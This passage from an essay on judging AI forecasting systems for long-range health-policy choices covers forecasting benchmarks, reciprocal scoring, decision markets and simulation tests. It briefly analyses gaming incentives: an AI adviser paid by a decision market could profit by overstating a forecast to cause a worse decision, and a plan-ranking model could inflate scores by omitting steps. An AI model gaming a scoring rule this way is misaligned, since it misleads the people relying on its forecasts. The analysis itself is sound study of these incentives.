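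Most entrants would have scored better by copying the market price. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own reference models, which lack the extra tools of an entry like Cassi's, scored 68.1 when given the market price and only 51.5 without it.

Without the correction for multiple tests, both Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus thinks this reading is fair because other people had singled them out before he ran his analysis. His argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. FRI singled out Cassi for its position on the same leaderboard, and the top entrant among hundreds has probably had some luck.

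FRI told Dominus that entrants in the main tournament have tools, so the market price on the day the forecast is due is the right standard for them. It designed the scoring so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. This standard is good for finding out who can improve on a market price. But there is no market price for the effect of district clinics on stroke deaths, and a system that slightly improves a good price might do much worse without one.

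### Questions that suit machines

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects further objections from a survey of forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. It published the article before the July results. Some respondents said that questions about weather, sport and finance favour AI systems, because looking up a lot of data helps more than judgment does. Another pointed out that ForecastBench tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

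FRI largely agrees about the questions. It calls market questions a better test in some ways, since they often require judgment about one-off events, and it publishes separate scores for dataset and market questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. Only Cassi and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Even market questions can be easy, because half of them have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent.

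This difference between the two kinds of question matters more to the ministry than the overall score. An AI system that does well on dataset questions would be a good choice for predicting next quarter's screening attendance from ten years of appointment records. Doing well on those questions is weaker evidence that it can predict whether the regional health boards will cooperate with a new programme.

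### One forecaster or a crowd

The human score on ForecastBench comes from a group's median forecast, and groups usually forecast better than their members. Suppose one person gives an event a 60 per cent chance, another gives it 90 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75 per cent, scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more.

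A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report on ForecastBench, objected that comparing a single model with a crowd of people was unfair. That objection is weaker now that leading entries like Cassi's also combine several models. Good Judgment complains that the test is unfair to people because superforecasters can't work in teams or update their forecasts.

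Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professionals, which deals with the first complaint. It also ranked everyone individually, and in spring nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, even though the two teams were almost level. This is partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak forecasters makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten.

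The individual ranking also overstates the professionals' lead, because it uses total points and bots often miss questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. It would have come fifth by average score, although the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when there are more entrants to rank. By summer, only four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

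An organisation should therefore compare the arrangements it could use. If the ministry would otherwise rely on one overworked analyst, the median of ten professionals is too high a standard for an AI system. If it could afford ten professionals, a single bot's score is weak evidence of how well ten good bots would perform together.

### From three months to ten years

These tournaments cover months, but the ministry has to think ten years ahead. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill extends beyond the shortest questions. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a tenth of the ministry's horizon.

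*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons why skill on short-range questions might not carry over to long-range ones. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting themselves, and nobody can do this many times with questions that take decades to settle. Success on short-range questions may also teach the wrong habits. Expecting little change is usually right over three months but can be badly wrong over ten years. Metaculus builds this habit into its own bots by including in their standard prompt a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

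Suppose one adviser thinks an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 0.5 per cent. Their forecasts would be 0.8 and 0.1 per cent for the next three months, and 26 and 5 per cent for the next ten years. If the first adviser is right, the second one's average Brier score will be worse by the square of the difference between their forecasts. This is 0.00004 on the three-month questions and 0.046 on the ten-year ones, over a thousand times as much. It would be very hard to tell these advisers apart by their scores in a short tournament, even though they would disagree strongly about a ten-year plan.

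AI companies already sell long-range forecasts. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7 per cent, with a sensible list of reasons. One was that the United States does not routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to show. The forecast may be good, but no one can score it for more than a decade, and the lack of counts may prevent scoring even then.

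Vague wording, like missing data, can make a forecast impossible to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that imprecise forecasts often can't be judged true or false, and that making a long-range forecast precise can take a lot of skill. If the ministry's staff predict that screening will bring "a significant improvement" by year ten, both parties in parliament will be able to claim that the figures support them.

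### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If skill does carry over, the forecasters with the best short-term records should get more weight on long-term questions. FRI had a chance to look for such a link after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In that tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and others as far ahead as 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and FRI described the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

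Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

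The biggest surprises came from AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

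FRI then compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the participants' accuracy did not support either side of the debate about existential risk.

Despite this result, the accurate forecasters may still be better at long-term questions. FRI correlated accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those beliefs are. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5 per cent. Four accurate forecasters say 4, 5, 5 and 6 per cent, while four inaccurate ones say 1, 2, 8 and 9 per cent. Both groups average 5 per cent, so the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero, even though the accurate forecasters are off by an average of half a percentage point and the inaccurate ones by three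 and a half.

The test might also have missed a real link. Scores based on 38 questions, several of them about the same unexpected development in AI, partly reflect luck. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in skill, and that the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.2. The expected correlation between scores and estimated risk is then 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the test would usually miss a link of this size. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

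FRI concludes only that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible. If an AI system outscores the ministry's staff on quarterly forecasts, that is a good reason to use it for those forecasts, but no one has yet shown how much extra weight its ten-year forecasts deserve.

The next group of questions will be settled in 2030, when FRI can check whether the people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One of those questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The organisers needed a question with a clear answer, and people might still be arguing about the definition.

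### Forecasts that have had decades to settle

A few researchers have waited long enough to check long-range forecasts directly. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over periods of up to 25 years. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

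Forecasting decades ahead is therefore not hopeless, at least on some topics. The results also suggest that short-term scores are better used to identify topics where expertise helps than to rank forecasters in general. If expertise improves short-range forecasts on a topic, there is more reason to trust it at longer range on that topic. For the ministry, a record of forecasts about earlier health programmes would be more relevant than a rank in a tournament about elections and car sales.

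Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing topics, and two topics are too few to show which other kinds of question would give similar results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, also notes that the study's findings are only about humans. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

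### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

Could the ministry score its ten-year forecasts now instead of waiting? Reciprocal scoring, which the economist Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the unknown outcome with the forecasts of a second group. Each member of the first group receives the score

(p − m)²

where p is the member's forecast and m is the median forecast of the second group, which the member cannot see. The second group can be scored against the first in the same way.

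Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that stroke deaths will fall by a tenth under the screening programme. If she believes the other group is as careful and well informed as she is, her best guess is that they will also arrive at about 30 per cent. Her best strategy is therefore to work out the true probability and report it. The ministry can score her as soon as both groups have answered. It could even ask about the clinics it decided not to fund, a question that no future event will settle.

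The method fails when both groups share an error, because it gives a member who disagrees a reason to hide a better forecast. Suppose FRI had used reciprocal scoring on the Olympiad question with two groups of superforecasters, both with a median of 2.3 per cent, and one member had thought the chance was 60 per cent. Reporting 60 per cent would have given her a score of (0.6 − 0.023)² = 0.33, far worse than the 0 she would have got for repeating the consensus. Judged by what happened, her Brier score would have been 0.16 and the consensus's 0.95.

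She would have the same reason to leave out anything the other group doesn't know. If the ministry scored its staff against a group of AI systems, an official who knew which regional boards would stall could improve her score by leaving that knowledge out of her forecast. Two groups of AI systems would have less private knowledge to leave out, but if they had learned from mostly the same text, they could agree closely and make the same mistakes.

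The ministry could add questions that will be settled within a year to check whether the two groups tend to be wrong together. This would expose some shared errors, such as too much optimism about attendance. But it could easily miss a mistaken belief about how ten years of screening affects stroke deaths, because that belief might not change any forecast for the first year.

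## Why a better forecaster may still decide worse

If the ministry learned that its AI system forecasts better than its staff, it would know which is better at only one step of the decision. Someone first had to think of screening and clinics as options and decide which facts were worth predicting. The ministry then has to estimate how much difference each programme would make, and weigh lives saved against the health gap and the cost. Forecasting tournaments don't test these other steps, because the organisers write the questions and the entrants only return probabilities.

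### A better score and a worse choice

A town has a 10 per cent chance of a flood. Evacuating causes a loss of 5 units and prevents all harm from the flood, while a flood without an evacuation causes a loss of 100. Anyone who puts the chance of a flood above 5 per cent should evacuate, because staying then has an expected loss of more than 5.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Decision | Expected cost |
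|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.096 | Stay | 10 |
| 25 per cent | 0.113 | Evacuate | 5 |

The first forecaster is closer to the truth and scores better, but the town does twice as badly by following her advice. Her error of 8 percentage points puts her forecast on the wrong side of the 5 per cent threshold, while the other forecaster's is on the right side despite an error of 15 points.

If evacuation cost 15 instead, the result would reverse. The town should then stay, as the first forecaster would advise, while the second would advise spending 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Averaged over every evacuation cost from 0 to 100, a town's expected cost is 50 × (B + q), where B is the forecaster's expected Brier score and q is the true chance of a flood. This is 9.8 for the first forecaster and 10.6 for the second. The Brier score is therefore a sensible guide for an organisation whose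 decisions have thresholds of every size. A town that knows its costs would do better to add up what following each forecaster would have cost it.

### Finding options and choosing what to ask

Choosing at random from a good shortlist can lead to a better result than choosing well from a poor shortlist. Suppose screening would save 1,000 lives and the clinics would save 900. An adviser with perfect foresight picks screening. If another adviser adds a tobacco tax that would save 2,000, a minister who picks one of the three plans at random will save 1,300 on average.

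Some questions also matter more to a decision than others. If the ministry would fund screening at any attendance above 40 per cent, and everyone expects between 55 and 70, an exact forecast of attendance would not help it decide. Whether the clinics could hire enough nurses may matter far more, but someone has to think of that question first.

Even within a single forecast, finding evidence and judging it are separate skills. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, a 2026 FutureSearch study by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about the last months of 2025. The agents searched an archive of about 16 million saved web documents so that they could not see later pages. When they did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143 (lower is better). When the researchers gave both models the same ready-made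 summaries and no search tool, Gemini did better, with 0.141 to Claude's 0.153.

Expert human forecasters then read 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. Some had scored badly, and others had scored much worse than those of a stronger system built by FutureSearch. The experts found a significant error of strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130. The agent most often misjudged what political or business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they had announced.

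One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. The agent ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, saw that the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it, and answered 30 per cent. It never searched for COP30, the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host, although the summit gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. The stronger system noticed the summit and answered 70 per cent. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

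The experts saw only forecasts that had scored poorly, so hindsight may have made the errors look more obvious. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this selection would have missed cases in which the agent was right for the wrong reason. The study also has no human forecasts of the same questions for comparison. The agents never had to propose or choose a course of action. A later version of the test is meant to include questions about what would happen if a government took a particular step, which are closer to what the ministry needs.

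### When an accurate forecast misstates an effect

Even if a ministry gets one accurate forecast of what will happen if it funds a programme and another of what will happen if it doesn't, the two forecasts can still mislead it.

Imagine a job-training programme that has no effect whatever. Good and bad economic years are equally common, and employment reaches the government's target in 70 per cent of the good years and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The government funds the programme in 80 per cent of good years, when it has money to spare, and in 20 per cent of bad ones. Over 1,000 such years, the record would look like this:

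| | Funded | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| Good years | 400 (280 successes) | 100 (70 successes) |
| Bad years | 100 (30 successes) | 400 (120 successes) |
| All years | 500 (310 successes, 62 per cent) | 500 (190 successes, 38 per cent) |

The 62 and 38 per cent are conditional forecasts, P(success | funded) and P(success | not funded). They are correct for years in which the government made each choice for its usual reasons. A minister who wants to know what effect the programme has needs an interventional forecast, P(success | do(fund)), which is the chance of success if someone imposes funding in good and bad years alike. That chance is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 50 per cent, and it is the same if someone imposes no funding. The apparent gain of 24 points comes entirely from the government's habit of funding the programme in good years.

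Scoring forecasts for accuracy makes the confusion worse. A forecaster who gives 62 per cent in funded years and 38 per cent in the others has an average Brier score of 0.236, where lower is better. One who knows that the programme does nothing, and answers 50 per cent every time, scores 0.25. The ministry would rank the first forecaster higher, and if it then treated the 24-point gap between her forecasts as the programme's effect, it would pay for a useless programme.

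Separate forecasts for good and bad years would correct this, because funding makes no difference within either kind of year. This works only if the forecaster knows what drove the government's choice, just as weighting the bail records worked only if the file contained whatever had influenced the judge. An AI system trained on records of past programmes has mostly seen programmes that somebody had a reason to fund, and that reason is often missing from the record.

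### Betting on each option

Decision markets are an attempt to turn conditional forecasts into choices. The economist Robin Hanson described them in a 1999 article. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) formally defines them as a separate market for each option and a rule that turns the final prices into a choice.

In the ministry's case, traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if the ministry funds screening and stroke deaths fall by a tenth. A second contract would pay $1 if it funds the clinics and deaths fall by the same amount. When trading closed, the ministry would fund the programme whose contract had the higher price and refund everyone who had bet on the other one. A price of 40 cents is supposed to mean a 40 per cent chance that deaths will fall by a tenth if that programme is funded.

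*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) extended this to a whole government, a system Hanson calls futarchy. Voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Politics would settle the disagreement over lives saved versus the health gap, and the market would only predict the effects of policies. Hanson also suggested a smaller test, telling Open Philanthropy (2014) that for about $1 million he could set up markets on the share prices of large American companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter.

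Critics object that such prices are conditional forecasts and have the same flaw as the 62 and 38 per cent figures. The 2015 essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a market on nuclear war under each presidential candidate. Events in North Korea might affect both the election and the risk of war, so the prices could differ even if the choice of president had no effect on that risk.

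In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of traders who think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard that the chair of the board may hate him enough to wreck the company. If she fired him, that would suggest the rumour was true, so traders would pay less for Tesla shares in the market where she fires him, even though firing him would in itself raise the price.

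Letting the prices make the decision would stop anyone's hidden motives from affecting it, but the worse option can still have the higher price. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund bets on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay almost $1 for a bet on it. If B always lands heads, they win $1. If it always lands tails, its price falls to nothing, the organisers flip A instead, and the traders get their money back.

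In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased, but he attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. In an experiment based on the coins, B traded far above A until the organisers revealed what B was, and the prices were right by the close. He therefore proposes announcing in advance when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that the bias reverses the ranking of two options only when it is large and of an unfavourable kind, which he considers rare.

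His advice is sound when the decision-maker controls the timing. In a variation that he also discusses, the organisers may flip a coin at any moment, and that is as likely to happen first as the news about B. If traders just break even and the higher price always wins, the price x of B satisfies

½(0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0

and is about 74 cents. With only a 50 per cent chance of being the heads coin, B would still trade at 67 cents and beat A. Hanson would deal with this by opening a new market before each possible decision date, with waiting as a third option. But a minister who has to choose in a week because the government is about to fall may not have time for one.

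Changing the payouts cannot solve the problem as long as the market refunds cancelled bets. Dynomight proves this with two traders who agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about how the coin would have landed when the bet is cancelled. They disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads, but they will pay the same price because a cancelled bet costs them nothing.

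Refunds can also make it profitable to cause a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can happen in certain decision markets, even with a fully informed trader who has no stake in the outcome. In a simple version, the market pays a trader for improving on the Brier score of the previous price, but only for the programme that the ministry funds. The market puts screening at 60 per cent, which is correct, and the clinics at 40 per cent, when the true figure is 55. If the trader moves the clinics to 55, the ministry funds screening and she earns nothing. If she moves them to 61, the ministry funds the clinics, which are the worse programme, and her expected reward is (0.40 − 0.55)² − (0.61 − 0.55)², or 0.019. An AI adviser rewarded in this way would have the same incentive to overstate a forecast.

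Many advisers have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that standard scoring methods assume experts don't care which option the decision-maker picks. A regional official who would run the new clinics, for example, has more to gain from their approval than from a good forecasting score.

### Sometimes choosing at random

The remedy is to make some decisions at random. In one version, proposed by Hanson, the ministry rolls two dice after the market closes. If both show a one, it flips a coin to choose between the programmes, and only bets made for that case count. The coin toss does not depend on the state of the economy or the minister's motives, so the prices are interventional forecasts.

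Another version pays out on every decision but gives each option some chance of selection and divides the payoffs by that chance. If the ministry funds the clinics with probability π, a trader's expected payoff is π × (1/π) times what an ordinary market would pay, so a trader who forecasts honestly can expect to earn as much as if both markets always settled. The bail court example used the same weights to account for missing defendants.

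*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used this method to choose which published studies researchers should try to repeat. Random choice has little downside there, because repeating a less interesting study harms nobody. In policy, the drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes pick an option that the forecasts show to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. If the clinics would save 1,000 fewer lives than screening, the dice would still select them one time in 72, which means about 14 fewer lives saved per decision on average. The minister would also have to carry out that choice publicly, or traders would stop believing in the lottery.

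With the dice, traders get their money back 35 times out of 36, so the stakes would have to be about 36 times as large to make research equally worthwhile. Hanson suggests instead rejecting at random 5 per cent of the changes that the market favours, since dropping a planned change usually costs less than making an unwanted one. He says this fixes the forecasts for rejected proposals but may leave those for adopted ones biased. However the ministry chose, it would still see the result of only one programme and wait ten years for it.

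### Ranking ventures before the results are in

Some researchers have avoided these problems by choosing strategic questions where the outcome of every option can be observed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays in advance for new products. Over three days in autumn 2025, while the projects were still raising money, AI models and people predicted which would raise more. All read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers deposited the predictions online before the results came in.

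Each model judged every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without access to AI or search engines. The design therefore meets all three of Meehl's conditions, and no model could have learned the answers in training.

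The ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, correlated 0.74 with the money raised. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. The model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and both were picked as the top scorers in their groups after the results were known. Averaging their two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, below the model's own 0.74. On a second set of 26 projects, with no human participants, the models did slightly worse but kept roughly the same order.

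The human results include a real case like the flood example. The managers ranked the projects far less accurately than the best investor did, but the five projects they rated highest raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, compared with 50 per cent for the investor's five. Most of the managers' mistakes were about mediocre projects, where a wrong ranking loses little money. One project raised $481,926, about two-fifths of the top five's total, so luck in ranking that project could account for much of the gap. The managers may therefore not be better investors, but the result still suggests that a more accurate forecaster can pick less valuable projects.

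Csaszar and colleagues show that AI models can be good at one kind of strategic evaluation. Their contest works because Kickstarter records what every project raised, regardless of which ones a forecaster prefers. The forecasters didn't have to invent a venture, spend money or respond to competitors. Money raised in a few weeks is also only a proxy for success, because a popular project may never deliver its product.

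Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, proposes a way to rank whole strategies whose results are years away. An AI model breaks each strategy into steps, and a fixed program calculates its value from the cost c of each step, its chance of success p and the final payoff V:

EV = −c₁ + p₁(−c₂ + p₂(… + pₙV))

The program counts the cost of a later step only if the earlier steps succeed. Its rules are fixed in advance, so the AI model can't raise its score with persuasive wording, and anyone can check the ranking when results arrive.

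The model can still raise a plan's score by leaving out steps. For example, a plan may have two steps, costing 10 and 20, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a payoff of 200. Its value is −10 + 0.5 × (−20 + 0.5 × 200), or 30. If the model omits the second step, the calculated value rises to 90, although the real plan is just as risky. Manchuliantsau reports this weakness and proposes automatic checks for missing steps.

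Manchuliantsau's pilot used 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014, 6 of which later succeeded. A simpler score from the same system, based on a description of each company as a whole, ranked the success above the failure in 68 of the 90 pairs of one success and one failure, an AUROC of 0.756. A basic formula did so in 63. With so few companies, the 95 per cent interval for the AUROC runs from 0.471 to 0.980, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Breaking the strategies into steps, the main idea of the proposal, did not measurably improve the ranking. An AI judge that could see the companies' names did better than one that couldn't, which is consistent with leakage in backtests. Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of the system.

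He distinguishes three things a test might measure: whether the ranking is right, whether the probabilities are right, and whether people who act on the ranking do better than they would have otherwise. The pilot addresses only the first, and it ranked different companies rather than alternative strategies for the same company. In the planned follow-up, strategies would be recorded in advance and researchers would check their milestones after periods such as 30, 90 and 180 days, which would also test the probabilities. To find out whether the ranking improves decisions, some founders would have to follow it while similar founders worked without it.

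## Simulated worlds, field trials and short-term stand-in measures

A programmer can save the state of a simulated country, fund screening, run the simulation for ten simulated years, then return to the saved state and fund the clinics instead. This produces results for both programmes, including the one the health ministry doesn't fund in real life. Comparing the results shows which adviser preferred the better programme, at least for the simulated country.

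### Rerunning a game for the intelligence services

Intelligence analysts often face the same problem as the ministry. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the example of an analyst who wants to predict how the Syrian civil war will affect other countries. Earlier civil wars are few and very different from one another, so policymakers guess what would have happened under other circumstances and fill the gaps with their favourite theories.

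IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up a programme called FOCUS to test conjectures about what would have happened if events had gone differently. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of different methods, so there was little evidence that organisations usually draw the right lessons from their failures. Hundreds of people made predictions about simulations because, as IARPA puts it, "we can't re-run history in the real world".

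Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, held shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. One simulation used Civilization V, a computer game about building empires, with the computer playing every side. In one task, the forecasters read a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca were by far the strongest power by turn 500. They then estimated how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. The organisers could find the answer by running the game repeatedly with and without the river.

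They needed many runs because chance affects each game. Suppose the river raises an empire's probability of survival from 50 to 60 per cent. If the organisers ran the game once with the river and once without it, there would be a 30 per cent chance that the empire survived only in the run with the river, and a 20 per cent chance that it survived only in the run without it. Otherwise, both runs would end the same way. With 1,000 runs each way, a difference of ten percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone.

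Four groups of people competed, including a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts at Mercyhurst University. A team of 30 superforecasters from Good Judgment answered 100 questions over a year and came first, 0.6 standard deviations above the students. The research company Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public, screened them with tests of intelligence and personality, and led them through a fixed process that alternated between individual work and discussion. Its group scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. A team from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students.

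One of the four simulations was an epidemic on a fictional island. The forecasters saw data from a single county and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters won every round, after talking to epidemiologists who had volunteered to help. The organisers also asked those epidemiologists for their own predictions, which were "way off", according to Mellers. Choosing advisers by profession would have meant choosing the wrong people for this task, although a volunteer's quick estimate is a weak test of what a professional could do with as much time as the superforecasters had.

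No research paper had documented these results when Quartz reported them. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) later presented some of the Raytheon BBN group's findings. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 what-if questions about a simulation. Averaging each member's earlier forecasts with the final ones reduced error slightly. But giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes made the team's what-if forecasts slightly worse.

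That difference was tiny (0.0019 on the error score) and may be due to chance, but it still gives no reason to choose a what-if adviser for a short record of ordinary forecasts. The superforecasters, whom Good Judgment had selected for years of accurate predictions about real events, are evidence that a long record may carry over to what-if questions even if a short one doesn't. The Charles River team had to adapt its method repeatedly, building five versions for five sets of challenges (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021, *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*).

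Some of the same researchers also tried what-if questions about real policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had superforecasters estimate how 13 American policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, and scored each person against another group's forecasts. The questions specified that the government would act immediately, so that nobody would treat a mask mandate as a sign of a worsening epidemic. In a separate experiment with questions that had known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against the outcomes. That is a good reason to take the ranking of policies seriously, but nobody can rerun 2020 to check it, as the FOCUS organisers could rerun their simulation to check answers about the Inca.

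### AI forecasters in copied games

All the competitors in the first round of FOCUS were people. Ezra Karger, who forecast for the Good Judgment team, later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The program plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines, with maps, covering each empire's cities, money, technology and wars. The AI models read this report and predict the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The rest of the game has already been played, so the predictions can be scored immediately, and the models could not find the answers by searching the web.

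The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an empire called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. These questions come from only 11 games and ten templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,655 unrelated questions would. If Komi collapses at turn 100, dozens of answers change together. The questions also call for ordinary forecasts, with no change imposed on the game.

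Nine models with complete results had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. They had understood the reports, because they all scored below 0.032 on questions about the current state of the game. They had difficulty predicting the distant future, and the average score worsened from 0.205 for turn 90 to 0.264 for turn 270.

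To test whether skill at this game carries over to the real world, Lee and colleagues compared how 30 models ranked on Freeciv and on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The rank correlation was 0.43 (1 would mean the same order). It was 0.63 for the nearest turn, only 0.17 for turn 210 and 0.48 for turn 270. Freeciv scores also had a correlation of 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so the link between game and real-world results may just mean that generally stronger models do better at both. Showing that the game measures forecasting skill in particular would require comparing equally capable models.

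In two small pilots, researchers copied a saved game, switched one empire's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the modified game continue. They could then score interventional forecasts against the result. All nine models' forecasts were closer to the truth on average, by 0.013 to 0.062, when the models were told about the change.

The gains don't mean that the models understood the effects well. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a dummy condition that changed nothing, its Brier score stayed about the same (0.165, against 0.169 with no condition). When it read that the empire had become a republic, its score worsened to 0.360. The content of the change, not the word "if", evidently altered its forecasts, but 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, too small to serve as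 a test, and propose running each game many times from the same starting point, as in FOCUS, so that the answer doesn't depend on luck in a single run.

The human comparison is weaker still. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two games by assigning probabilities to ranges of values for quantities such as the number of cities. Their combined error was 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 for spreading probability evenly across the ranges. The AI models answered a larger set of questions, so the human and AI scores are not directly comparable. The contrast with FOCUS also suggests that conditions matter a great deal, since its superforecasters could run 50 practice games, read players' forums and argue with teammates, some of whom knew the game. A ministry that wanted a fair test would have to give its staff as much time as they would spend on a real decision.

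A simulation can also produce as many disasters as researchers want to study. *ForecastBench-Sim* includes a result from *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper on the same game. For each empire's treasury, a model had to name a level that the true value would fall below only 10 per cent of the time. For the most distant turns, the true value was lower about half the time. A model can do well for many turns by continuing a trend, then badly misjudge how much a war could cost. Real forecasting tournaments rarely include enough wars or crashes to reveal this weakness.

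### Managing a simulated company

Forecasters in these tests only predict, but a simulation can also let humans and AI make decisions. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a 2024 Harvard Business Review article by Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 344 people, some of them students and others senior executives at a bank, ran a simulated car company. The players tried to raise its market value for as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them. GPT-4o played the same game.

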